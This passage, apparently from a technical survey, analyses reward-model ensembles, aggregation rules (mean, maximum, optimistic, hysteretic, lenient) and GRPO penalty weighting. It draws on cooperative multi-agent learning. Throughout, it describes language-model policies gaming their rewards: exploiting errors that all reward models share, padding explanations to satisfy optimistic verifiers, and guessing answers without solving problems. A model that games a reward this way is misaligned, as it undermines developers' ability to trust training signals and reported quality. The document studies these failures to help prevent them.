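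Separating these cases takes information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise. Another reward model is a doubtful source of that information. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Checkable answers are a better source where they exist. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, averaging four evaluators failed to prevent reward hacking, but giving a single evaluator the correct answer on 1% of training prompts largely prevented it.

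### Choosing the best of K candidates

Reward hacking depends on the errors on the responses that optimization selects, which may be much larger than the errors on typical responses. Afrin and Shihab therefore bound the error for best-of-n sampling with K candidates under the mean rule. They assume that large errors are no more common than a normal distribution would allow. More precisely, if z is the mean error on a candidate, the average of e^(tz) must be at most e^(t²V/2) for every t, where V equals Var(ē) if the errors are normal.

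For any positive t, e^(t × largest z) is no greater than the sum of e^(tz) over the K candidates, and the average of that sum is at most K × e^(t²V/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[largest z] ≤ (log K)/t + tV/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log K/V), which gives

E[largest z] ≤ √(2V log K).

Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the ensemble overrates the selected response by at most this amount on average. The selected response's true quality falls short of the best of the K candidates by at most twice this amount, because the ensemble may also have underrated the best one.

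With σ² = 1 and 32 candidates, the bound on overrating is 2.63 for one model, 1.18 for five uncorrelated models and 2.04 for five with a correlation of 0.5. Increasing the candidates to 1,024 multiplies each bound by only √2. This slow growth is reassuring for best-of-n sampling from a fixed policy, but much less so for training. The bound requires the errors to stay centred on zero as the search proceeds, but the policies that drifted into lists and overlong summaries had moved to responses that the models systematically overrated. Afrin and Shihab say that their guarantee does not extend to policy training in which this condition fails.

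They also audited real reward models. In one test, which used a held-out model from another family to measure quality, four models from three families counted as about 1.5 independent models. Compared with a single model, the four reduced the overrating of the best of 32 responses from 1.19 to 0.80 with one text generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The researchers tested only one group of four, so some of the gain may depend on which models were in it. The figure of 1.5 may also be too low, because any mistake by the held-out model looks like an error shared by all the others.

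A second audit avoided both problems by using mathematics problems with known answers and testing every combination of five reward models. The full ensemble selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No aggregation rule was reliably better than the mean, which selected a correct solution for 10.0% of the test problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted rule. Only 3% of the generator's solutions were correct, which would make a modest difference between rules hard to detect.

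### Why averaging works in theory

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging enough reward models closes the gap to training on true quality. Their theorem seems to conflict with these results because it assumes that the models are independent draws from a distribution whose average is the true quality of every response. For n reward models, the squared error of the mean is the sum of n squared individual errors and n(n − 1) products of two different models' errors, divided by n². Under the theorem's assumption, the products average to zero, leaving σ²/n. In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, each product averages ρσ², so the squared error approaches ρσ² as the developer adds models.

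The theorem requires the reward models' errors, measured from true quality, to be independent. Fine-tuning five models with different seeds does not guarantee this, even though no run affects another. If the comparisons lead every run to overrate lists, the average of infinitely many runs will overrate lists too. The theorem assumes there is no such systematic bias, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave to future work. Even without it, the constant in their bound can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so a developer who uses a weak penalty may need a very large ensemble to benefit from the guarantee.

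### Agreement among teammates and among reward models

In the Climbing game, agreement is part of success, and the players can judge how good their agreement is from the payoff, since a pair that settles on (B, B) receives 7 instead of 11. When five reward models all give a response a score of 9, there is no payoff to check that score against. Their agreement is only evidence of the response's quality, and that evidence is weaker the more often the models would agree when they are wrong.

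In Kohli's results, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was therefore about four times as common when the majority was right as when it was wrong, which makes it useful evidence that the majority is right. But nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items, compared with 9.1% for these nine.

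Training pushes a policy toward responses that score well, including any that all the reward models overrate. Agreement among the models is therefore weaker evidence of quality for the policy's responses than for an ordinary sample fixed in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the policy trained with four evaluators eventually settled on stock patterns of reasoning that most of them endorsed, even when the solutions were wrong.

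## Distributed Q-learning and scoring by the highest reward model

The aggregation rules discussed so far either average the members' scores or favor the low ones. Distributed Q-learning, the oldest of the team methods, instead keeps only the best results. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) proposed it for independent learners in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Its closest counterpart for an ensemble is to score each response by whichever reward model rates it highest.

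### Values that never fall

In a repeated game, a player that takes action a and receives reward r updates its estimate by

Q(a) ← max{Q(a), r}.

A higher reward replaces the old estimate outright, and a lower one changes nothing, so the player ignores its teammates' mistakes.

After the players of the Climbing game have tried all nine cells, player 1 has stored the row maximums 11, 7 and 6, and player 2 has stored the column maximums 11, 7 and 5, so both choose A.

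The same argument holds for any table of fixed payoffs. Each action's value ends up as the highest payoff in its row or column, so a player's largest stored value is the highest payoff in the whole table. Exploration can't undo this, because a bad result never lowers a value. However, the values have to start low. Wei and Luke warn that the method may be unable to learn at all if they start high. For example, if every value in the Climbing game started at 20, no reward would be high enough to replace one.

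Players with correct values can still fail to coordinate when a game has two best outcomes. In the penalty game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced alongside the Climbing game, (A, A) and (C, C) both give a reward of 10, but if one player chooses A and the other chooses C, the reward is a penalty, such as −100. Both players store a value of 10 for A and for C, so if each broke the tie at random, they would choose different actions half the time.

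Lauer and Riedmiller therefore added a rule that a player switches to another action only when that action's value rises above every value in the player's table. If all values start equally low, the highest value in each table is the best reward the pair has received so far, so both players see a new highest value in the same round. Suppose (A, A) is the first cell to give a reward of 10. Both players then switch to A. When (C, C) later gives 10 too, it only equals the highest value, so neither player switches.

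Wei and Luke ran distributed Q-learning and ordinary Q-learning 10,000 times on each of four games. The table gives the share of runs that ended at the best joint action.

| Method | Climbing game, fixed rewards | Climbing game, partly random | Climbing game, fully random | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 28% | 39% | 100% |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% | 100% |

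In the partly random version, (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, which makes it the kind of cell that Palmer and colleagues warned about. Once the players see a single 14, they permanently rank it above the reliable 11 from (A, A), and the chance that they haven't seen one after ten plays of (B, B) is about one in a thousand. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, used other settings and found that only 7% of runs succeeded in this game.

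The designers knew of this limit. In *Karlsruhe Brainstormers*, a description of a simulated robot soccer team, Riedmiller, Merke and colleagues (2001) wrote that the algorithm was for deterministic environments and that they were still extending it to random ones. Random environments are difficult because an independent learner can't tell a teammate's mistake from bad luck. Amato notes that it could average over the luck only if it could observe its teammates' actions. Lauer and Riedmiller later found a way for learners to tell joint actions apart without observing them, by keeping lists of values in a common order. Matignon and colleagues report that this version has a convergence proof, but the lists grow too quickly for games with many states.

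### The highest of five scores

If the policy's teammate picks which reward model scores each response, distributed Q-learning stores the highest score any model gives that response. In the example table, it settles on "fools one", which Model 5 scores at 10. A developer who drew one of the five models at random each time would have an 89% chance of scoring "fools one" with Model 5 within ten draws. After that, the stored value would stay at 10.

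Model 5's mistake has the same effect as the lucky 14 in the partly random Climbing game, because no later score can lower the value. The cause is different, since a frozen reward model's scores never change. The tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because it prevents mismatches between players and here there is only one policy.

In this example, with "good", "plain" and "fools one" equally likely at the start and a KL penalty of weight β = 1, training on the maximum lowers average true quality from 5 to 2.7. Training on the mean raised it to 7.4.

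The maximum is also biased upward when no model has a gross flaw. Suppose two models' errors, x and y, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their maximum is

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

The first term averages zero. The difference x − y is normal with variance 2, so |x − y| averages 2/√π and the maximum averages 1/√π, or about 0.56. The maximum averages 1.16 for five models and 1.97 for 25. Adding models makes the mean more accurate but increases the maximum's bias.

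A constant bias would do no harm, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which responses training favors. If the errors had the same spread for every response, the maximum of five models would rank responses more reliably than a single model, because its error has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for one model and 0.45 for the mean of five.

In practice, however, the members disagree more about some responses than others. If their errors have standard deviation σ, the bias is 1.16σ. A response of quality 8 with σ = 0.5 receives an average reward of 8.6, and one of quality 6 with σ = 3 receives 9.5. Taking the maximum therefore gives a bonus for disagreement, which tends to be greatest on the unfamiliar responses that training produces. Correlation between the members' errors shrinks the bonus, to 0.82σ at a correlation of 0.5, but only because the members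 then share more of their error, which no aggregation rule can remove.

A developer can also be less optimistic. Hahami and colleagues' optimistic formula, β log E[e^(r/β)], approaches the maximum when β is small and the mean when β is large.

| Reward | "Good" | "Plain" | "Fools one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 5 | 7.25 | 5 | 4.91 |
| Optimistic, β = 1 | 7.78 | 5 | 8.39 |
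| Maximum | 8 | 5 | 10 |

At β = 5, the formula ranks the three responses correctly. It also widens the lead of "good" over "plain" by discounting Model 5's mistakenly low score. "Fools one" overtakes "good" once β falls below about 1.5. Mild optimism can undo a mistaken low score, as the team methods are meant to do, but the safe amount depends on how large the mistaken high scores are, which the developer doesn't know. "Fools all" scores 9 and beats "good" at every setting.

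### Training on an optimistic verifier

The best evidence about optimistic errors comes from an experiment in which the researchers could compute the true reward exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, which can combine in 124,416 ways. That is few enough for a program to find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine a decision.

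The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. P is precision, the share of cited features that matter, and R is recall, the share of a smallest sufficient set of features that the explanation cites. The researchers then trained the policy on various faulty verifiers (programs or models that check a response and return a reward) while recording the true reward of every response.

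One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant ones. An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter gets the maximum score from this verifier, but its precision is 0.375 and its true reward is about 0.55.

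After 150 training steps, the verifier's average score on requests from unseen rule sets was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained on the exact reward reached an average of 0.871. A verifier that measured only recall failed in the same way: its score ended at 0.974 and the true reward at 0.692.

Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. Low scores do little harm by themselves. A verifier with one access rule missing underrated explanations by more than 0.3 by the end of training, yet the policies trained on it reached 0.875 and 0.840, because it still ranked explanations almost correctly. They therefore measured selection error, the proportion of pairs in which a verifier gives the worse explanation the higher score. They multiplied this by the share of training steps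 that changed the policy, since a step has no effect when every response gets the same score. For a given value of this product, optimistic verifiers reduced true reward 2.3 times as much as pessimistic ones.

That ratio depends heavily on the adjustment for steps without effect. A noisy, pessimistic verifier that misread 15% of the features had a selection error of 0.143 and reduced true reward by 0.19 and 0.22 in two runs. The recall verifier had a similar selection error, 0.132, and reduced true reward by 0.18, but half of its training steps had no effect. Pessimistic errors can therefore do as much total damage as optimistic ones. They are easier to notice because the noisy verifier's own scores fell along with the true reward, whereas the optimistic verifiers' scores were nearly perfect.

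In a replication with different software, a second base model and other training settings, training on the sufficiency verifier reduced the true reward in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss was smaller than in the original runs, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218, and changes to numerical precision, the number of trained parameters and the amount of training did not explain the gap. Optimistic errors were again more harmful, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. As predicted, the loss was larger when the starting policy was better at the task, rising from 0.017 to 0.087.

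All of these were single verifiers, so the experiment did not test the maximum of an ensemble. The experiment's measure of selection error also applies to the example table, where the four responses form six pairs. The maximum ranks five pairs wrongly, and its scores are 3.5 points too high on average. The mean ranks two pairs wrongly, and the minimum ranks three wrongly and ties on one. The example exaggerates the difference because it includes two responses that exploit errors, but the maximum still scores responses too high, especially the wrong ones, and both of these properties did damage in the experiment.

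### Optimism when new labels arrive

Optimism makes more sense if the responses it selects then receive real feedback. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used it this way for teams. In their method, EMAX, each agent has several networks that estimate the value of its actions. While exploring, the agent chooses the action with the highest

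mean estimate + β × standard deviation of the estimates,

where β here sets the strength of the bonus. In one of their examples, two agents have to lift a heavy object at the same moment. The reward for trying to lift depends on what the teammate does, so it varies and the networks disagree about it. The bonus sends the agents back to exactly those situations, and the disagreement fades once they lift the object reliably.

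EMAX uses optimism only to choose which actions to explore, whereas distributed Q-learning builds it into the learned values. EMAX's networks learn from targets based on the mean estimate, and in evaluation each agent takes the action that most of its networks rank first. Across 21 tasks with a shared reward, EMAX improved on three standard algorithms by 60%, 47% and 538%.

Developers who keep training the reward model along with the policy can gather human comparisons in a similar way. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that the variety of new response pairs usually depends on the policy's randomness. A good response that the policy rarely produces may therefore never get a label.

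Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a bonus to pairs that differ in ways past comparisons have not covered. In the simplest case, where the new pair and all n pairs already compared differ by one unit in the same single feature, the bonus is proportional to 1/√(λ + n), where λ is a small constant that keeps the bonus finite at the start. With λ = 1, three comparisons halve the bonus and 99 reduce it to a tenth. The disagreement of a frozen ensemble does not decline this way, so a bonus based on it would reward "fools one" throughout training. The method outperformed several existing ones. Assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the method's choices can fall short of the best policy's.

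An uncertainty bonus may not always be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that a learner can collect comparisons efficiently by following its current estimates alone, and supports the proof with small simulations. One possible reason is that the KL penalty never reduces a response's probability to zero, so even a policy trained without a bonus keeps producing some unlikely responses.

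The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). The method used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare, and updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, a 9-billion-parameter model matched the result of conventional training on 200,000. The often-quoted thousandfold saving is an extrapolation to a million labels. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels in place of human annotators, and the tenfold saving reflects several changes, not exploration alone. One change was to add a small constant to every training signal, which gave good outcomes more weight than equally bad ones and prevented a collapse late in training.

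*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also used a reward model in place of annotators. For each prompt, it counts how many ensemble members rank each candidate response first. If the members disagree enough, AERO draws one member at random, pairs that member's top-ranked response with the response on which the members' comparisons vary most, and sends the pair to the annotator. If the members mostly agree, the ensemble supplies the label itself. That label is used only to train the policy, because reward models trained on it would be learning from the ensemble's own predictions. With the same number of labels, AERO produced better policies than Singhal and colleagues' adaptation of an existing method with an optimistic bonus.

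In the four-response example, this procedure could correct Model 5's errors but would leave "fools all" ranked first. Four members rank "fools all" first, and Model 5 ranks "fools one" first. If AERO draws Model 5, it pairs "fools one" with "good", because Model 5 scores "fools one" eight points above "good" and the others score it six points below. Annotators would almost always choose "good", and training on their labels would correct both of Model 5's errors. But all five members would then rank "fools all" first. AERO would find no disagreement, stop sending the prompt to annotators and use the ensemble's own labels to train the policy towards "fools all".

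## Hysteretic learning and weaker updates from bad outcomes

Distributed Q-learning never lowers a value, so a single misleadingly high reward can leave it permanently too high. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007), proposed a compromise in which bad results still lower a value, but more slowly than good results raise it.

### Two learning rates

After taking action a and receiving reward r, a hysteretic player computes the error δ = r − Q(a) and updates its estimate by

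Q(a) ← Q(a) + αδ if δ ≥ 0,
Q(a) ← Q(a) + βδ if δ < 0,

where β is smaller than α. (In this section β is a learning rate, not the weight of the KL penalty.) Equal rates give ordinary Q-learning, and β = 0 gives a player that ignores every bad result.

The ratio k = α/β measures how optimistic the player is. If the rewards for an action vary, its value stops drifting when the upward and downward corrections balance on average:

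α E[(r − Q)₊] = β E[(Q − r)₊],

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that k = 10 and that player 2 of the Climbing game chooses at random. Row A then pays 11, −30 or 0 equally often, so its value satisfies 10(11 − Q) = (Q + 30) + Q and settles at 6.67. Row B settles at 3.33 and row C at 5.42. Player 1 therefore prefers A, whereas plain averages favored C. The same calculation puts A ahead for any k above 7.

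Matignon and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 (k = 10) and ran 3,000 trials of 7,500 rounds each. Hysteretic players ended on a best joint action in 99.5% of Climbing game trials and 99.8% of penalty game trials. The rates were 12.1% and 64% for ordinary Q-learning, and 95.8% and 50.6% for distributed Q-learning. The distributed players did badly in the penalty game because the version tested lacked Lauer and Riedmiller's rule for switching actions.

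The method also worked in games whose state changes. When two predators had to corner a prey on a grid, hysteretic learners did as well as one central learner that controlled both, although each predator's table was a fifth the size of the central learner's. In a version with four predators that saw only approximate positions, ordinary learners had not found even a mediocre strategy after 10 million steps. Hysteretic learners reached about 115 captures per 1,000 steps.

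*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer and Bloembergen, 2018) reports that hysteretic learners do well when rewards are fixed but tend to do worse when they are random. The balance equation shows why. If (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, its value settles at 14k/(k + 1). The learner needs a k below about 3.67 to value (A, A), which reliably gives 11, more than (B, B). But it needs a k above 7 to value A more than C with a random partner, so no fixed k meets both conditions. Later methods avoid this conflict by reducing the player's optimism over time.

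### Shrinking negative advantages

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* applies the same idea to policy gradients. It starts from MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and replaces each advantage A with

max(ηA, A), where η is between 0 and 1.

Positive advantages stay unchanged, and negative ones are multiplied by η, which has the same role as β/α. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary MAPPO. The main version, OptiMAPPO, sets η = 0, which removes negative advantages.

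The paper proves that an optimal policy is a fixed point of this update, meaning that training leaves it unchanged. No action has a positive advantage under an optimal policy, so there is nothing to reinforce. However, this does not guarantee that training will find the optimum. In the Climbing game, neither player gains by switching away from (B, B) on its own, so no action has a positive advantage there either, and a pair that had fully settled on (B, B) would also stay there.

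OptiMAPPO outperformed strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. The tasks included 11 simulations in which separate agents control the joints of one robot, and six layouts of Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. In one running-robot task, results improved steadily as η fell, but on one Overcooked layout η = 0.8 worked as well as η = 0. OptiMAPPO learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks because it discards the information in negative advantages.

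A hysteretic version of deep Q-learning did poorly in Overcooked. Its value estimates rose with more optimism, and the most optimistic setting performed worst. OptiMAPPO avoids this inflation because its critic learns from all rewards, good and bad. The researchers left misleading random rewards to future work. This gap is important for ensembles because drawing a reward model at random makes the reward random.

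### Drawing one reward model at random

Suppose a developer keeps a value for each response in the example table and updates it with the score of one member, drawn at random each time. Four models score "good" at 8 and Model 5 scores it at 2, so its value settles where

α × (4/5)(8 − Q) = β × (1/5)(Q − 2), which gives Q = (32k + 2)/(4k + 1).

Four models score "fools one" at 2 and Model 5 scores it at 10, which gives Q = (10k + 8)/(k + 4).

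| k | "Good" | "Plain" | "Fools one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | 5 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 5 | 4.67 |
| 10 | 7.85 | 5 | 7.71 |
| 11 | 7.87 | 5 | 7.87 |
| 100 | 7.99 | 5 | 9.69 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives 8k² = 88k, so "fools one" overtakes "good" once k exceeds 11. "Fools all" stays at 9 and beats "good" at every k.

The k of 10 that worked in the Climbing game is only just below this threshold, and the margin is too thin to rely on because the values keep fluctuating as long as the draws continue. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the value of "fools one" would vary around 7.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it would often exceed that of "good".

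The threshold also depends on how badly Model 5 errs, and would rise to about 22 if Model 5 scored "fools one" at 9. Some optimism helps, though, when the serious error is a low score. If Model 5 scored "good" at −8, the mean would rank "good" below "plain", but any k between about 1.1 and 9.2 would rank it above both "plain" and "fools one".

The developer could also solve the balance equation directly from the five scores, without drawing members at random. Hysteretic learning then becomes another optimistic aggregation rule. It gives the mean at k = 1 and approaches the maximum as k grows.

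Removing negative advantages is less risky than using a very large k. A hysteretic learner compares each score with the response's own value, which optimistic updates have already raised, whereas OptiMAPPO compares it with the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy nearly always gives "good", so its average reward is 6.8. Four times in five, the drawn model scores "good" at 8, for an advantage of 1.2, and clipping sets the negative advantage from the fifth model's low score to zero. The average advantage after clipping is 0.96. For "fools one" it is (10 − 6.8)/5, or 0.64, so the updates still favor "good". "Fools one" would become more likely relative to "good" only if Model 5 scored it above 11.6. The corresponding threshold is 26 for the mean and 8 for the maximum.

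The asymmetry has a different effect if the developer averages the scores before computing advantages. "Good" then gets 6.8 every time, and no later step can give one member more weight than another. If "good", "plain" and "fools one" are equally likely, their advantages are 1.67, −0.13 and −1.53. Removing the negative advantages changes how fast the policy moves away from the two worse responses, but "good" still has the highest reward. The asymmetry also doesn't correct Model 5's mistake about "good", which is already part of the mean.

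### The policy as its own unreliable teammate

Weakening updates from low scores to give a frozen reward model time to improve is pointless, because its scores are fixed. But the policy is still learning, and it writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A good opening can therefore score badly because the policy cannot yet continue it well. The policy's later choices act as an unreliable teammate, and training can improve them.

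For example, suppose a cautious opening always scores 5. An ambitious opening scores 9 if the policy continues it well and 1 if it does not, and the policy currently succeeds 30% of the time. The ambitious opening averages 3.4, so ordinary training moves away from it, although it would average 7.4 if the policy learned to succeed 80% of the time. This is relative overgeneralization within a single policy. Hysteretic learning would favor the ambitious opening for any k above 2.33. A developer who averages the members' scores first can give less weight to the policy's mistakes in this way without favoring the reward model that gives the highest scores.

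Many reasoning models train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that does without a critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group's mean reward)/(group's standard deviation).

Every token in the response receives this same advantage. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, GRPO identifies good responses but not the tokens that made them good. *TACO* (2026) describes how, as a result, training a model to use software tools penalizes a correct first step whenever a later tool call spoils the answer.

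One remedy is to find the first wrong step in a failed response. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, which does this with a process reward model, a model that scores individual steps. VPPO rewards the steps before the first wrong one and penalizes the rest. This is more precise than discounting every bad outcome, but it relies on another reward model being right.

Much of the evidence on unequal weighting comes from mathematics problems, where a response earns one reward if it is right and another if it is wrong. These experiments cannot fully test the argument about openings, because with only two possible rewards, unequal weighting never changes which opening ranks first. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, an opening that succeeds with probability p has the hysteretic value kp/(kp + 1 − p), which rises with p for every k.

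Policy gradients behave similarly. With only two possible rewards, moving towards right answers and moving away from wrong ones change the policy in the same direction on average. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, multiplying negative advantages by η < 1 scales the average first update on that problem by 1 − p + ηp without changing its direction. Any benefit or harm must come from other effects, such as small samples, repeated updates on the same responses, or a shift of weight from easy problems to hard ones.

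### Evidence for weaker penalties

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the side effects of penalizing incorrect responses. For each mathematics question, they made a single GRPO update on eight responses, recorded how much the likelihood of the correct responses changed, and then reset the model. On some questions, the correct responses became only slightly more likely, or even less likely. Removing the negative advantages often made the gain several times larger, but it reduced the gain on some questions.

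The wrong responses tended to be nearly right where the gains were smallest. Deng and colleagues therefore looked for the tokens in wrong responses whose penalties most held back the correct responses, and reduced only those penalties. Many of these tokens belonged to valid steps. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Average accuracy |
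|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.14% |
| GRPO without negative advantages | 39.84% |
| GRPO with reduced penalties on selected tokens | 41.94% |

Removing all penalties hurt performance, but removing them only for selected tokens improved it slightly, by 0.8 points. That gain is weak evidence by itself, since most of it comes from solving one more problem in a 30-problem competition. Three other models gained 0.9 to 2.4 points.

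*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the weighting much more. The model reviews a failed attempt, identifies the turn where it went wrong and tries again from there. Training skips the opening that the two attempts share, triples positive advantages and leaves negative ones unchanged. The researchers removed one component at a time from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text.

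| Version | ALFWorld | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.928 | 0.721 |
| Without tripled positive advantages | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Without skipping the shared opening | 0.914 | 0.706 |
| Without review and retries | 0.894 | 0.562 |
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.474 |

Protecting the shared opening addresses misplaced blame most directly, but tripling the positive advantages helped more. Shi and colleagues explain the tripling by a different problem. Most attempts at hard tasks fail, and penalties alone take probability away from wrong tokens without directing it towards right ones, so the policy becomes more random.

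*MASPO* (Fu, Lin et al., 2026) argues for damping penalties because a correct answer confirms the reasoning behind it, whereas a wrong answer does not show which step failed. GRPO's formula also penalizes rare failures most heavily. If seven of eight responses are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, but if only one is right, each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.38. But a lone failure on an easy question probably shares most of its reasoning with the correct responses.

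MASPO limits how far an update can lower the probabilities of tokens in a failed response, and the limit is tighter for larger penalties. Compared with GRPO, it raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 58.9% to 61.8% for one with 7 billion, and from 53.6% to 56.4% for one with 14 billion.

Most of this improvement came from other parts of the method. Without damping, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.9%. A damping strength of 0.03 worked best, adding 0.9 points, while 0.1 gave 60.7%, slightly worse than no damping. At the best strength, the limit for an advantage of −2.65 is only about 7% tighter. The same setting also lets successes move the policy further, so the 0.9-point gain does not measure the effect of damping alone.

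### Evidence for keeping penalties

Penalties also make a policy explore. *e3* (Setlur, Yang et al., 2025) compared GRPO with a version without negative advantages, on mathematics problems and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Without penalties, the policy's choice of next token became much less varied, and it tried fewer distinct solutions to Countdown. It also benefited less when allowed to write responses twice as long as in training.

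Part of the explanation is that penalizing a wrong response lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the marker that ends it, so the model becomes more likely to continue with another check or attempt. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of failing and the model can recognize a correct answer, making five attempts lowers the chance of failure to 33%.

Setlur and colleagues simulated this with a simple policy that could choose among 100 actions or stop. Under GRPO, its average response grew from 15 to 45 actions, after which it found the correct action and its reward rose. Without negative advantages, neither its response length nor its reward increased. The benefit depends on the ability to check answers. Penalties helped far less on multiplication problems, which the language model was poor at checking.

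Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three models on correct responses only, on wrong responses only, and on both. Training on correct responses alone made the models more repetitive and their answers shorter, while training on wrong responses alone preserved variety and made answers longer. Using both gave the best results overall.

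When trained only on correct responses, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working through the problems, which Tang and colleagues call reward hacking. The policy received no penalty for wrong guesses and the same reward for a lucky guess as for a full solution. Training only on wrong responses eventually made the same model produce garbled text.

The researchers also multiplied the positive or the negative advantages by factors from 0.2 to 5 while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The effect depended mainly on the ratio between the two, and validation results were best when positive advantages had half the weight of negative ones. This is the reverse of hysteretic learning and far from the threefold weight on successes that worked for Shi and colleagues.

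Differences in training data may explain some of this conflict. Shi and colleagues trained their policy partly on retries the model wrote with the help of its own diagnosis, so these retries differed from what the policy would ordinarily produce. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) cites earlier work in which weaker negative signals helped with such off-policy data, meaning responses the current policy did not generate.

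The number of updates per batch of responses may also matter, because each update moves the policy further from the version that generated them. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) uses this to explain a related disagreement about whether training should concentrate on likely or unlikely tokens. The two sides used 2 and 16 updates per batch. With more updates, the probabilities of unlikely tokens drift furthest, and the limits that GRPO inherits from PPO exclude more of those tokens from training. The same factor might explain the conflicting results on penalties, but this is still a conjecture.

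## Lenient learning and tolerance that fades with experience

A hysteretic learner keeps the same degree of optimism throughout training, and no fixed degree suits the partly random Climbing game. A lenient learner starts out very optimistic and becomes less so. It ignores most bad outcomes while its teammates are still exploring, then ignores fewer of them as all the agents' behavior stabilizes.

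Palmer and Bloembergen trace lenient learning to Potter and De Jong's work on cooperative coevolution. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (2013, revised from a 2005 report), Panait, Sullivan and Luke argued that learners should become less lenient as they gain experience. They tested this first on coevolution, rating each action by the highest reward it earned with several trial partners. Using ten partners therefore meant ignoring the nine lowest rewards. One test problem had a broad peak worth 950 and a narrow one worth 1,050. With the same total number of evaluations, results averaged 960 with one partner, 1,042 with nine, and 1,047 when the number started at ten and dropped to two after five rounds. This schedule beat every fixed number of partners on three of five problems and all but one of the fixed numbers on a fourth, and made no detectable difference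 on the fifth. Part of the gain probably came from saving evaluations for later rounds, which would not help a developer who already has five scores for each response.

### A temperature for each action

Panait and colleagues then adapted the idea to Q-learning, and Wei and Luke developed it into an algorithm called LMRL2. Each action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% whenever the player chooses that action. A reward at or above the current estimate always updates it in the usual way. The player ignores a lower reward with probability

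P = e^(−1/(θT)),

where θ sets how long the tolerance lasts. With θ = 1, the player ignores 98% of low rewards at first, half of them after about 700 choices of the action, and 5% after 1,000.

On average, lenient learning is hysteretic learning with a ratio k = 1/(1 − P) that falls from about 50 to 1. In the partly random Climbing game, a player needed a k above 7 to avoid the safe action and below 3.67 to avoid being misled by lucky payoffs of 14. With θ = 1, an action's k falls below 7 after about 410 choices and below 3.67 after about 550, so a lenient player can meet the first condition early and the second later.

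A hysteretic learner could also raise its lower learning rate over time. Amato explains that a separate temperature for each action is more flexible, because the learner can stay tolerant of actions it has rarely tried while judging familiar ones by their averages. Panait and colleagues show this in the fully random Climbing game. Both players first overrate B because it sometimes gives a reward of 14. As they keep choosing B, its temperature falls, its low rewards begin to count, and its value drops. They have tried A less often, so they still forgive A's low rewards and start to prefer it.

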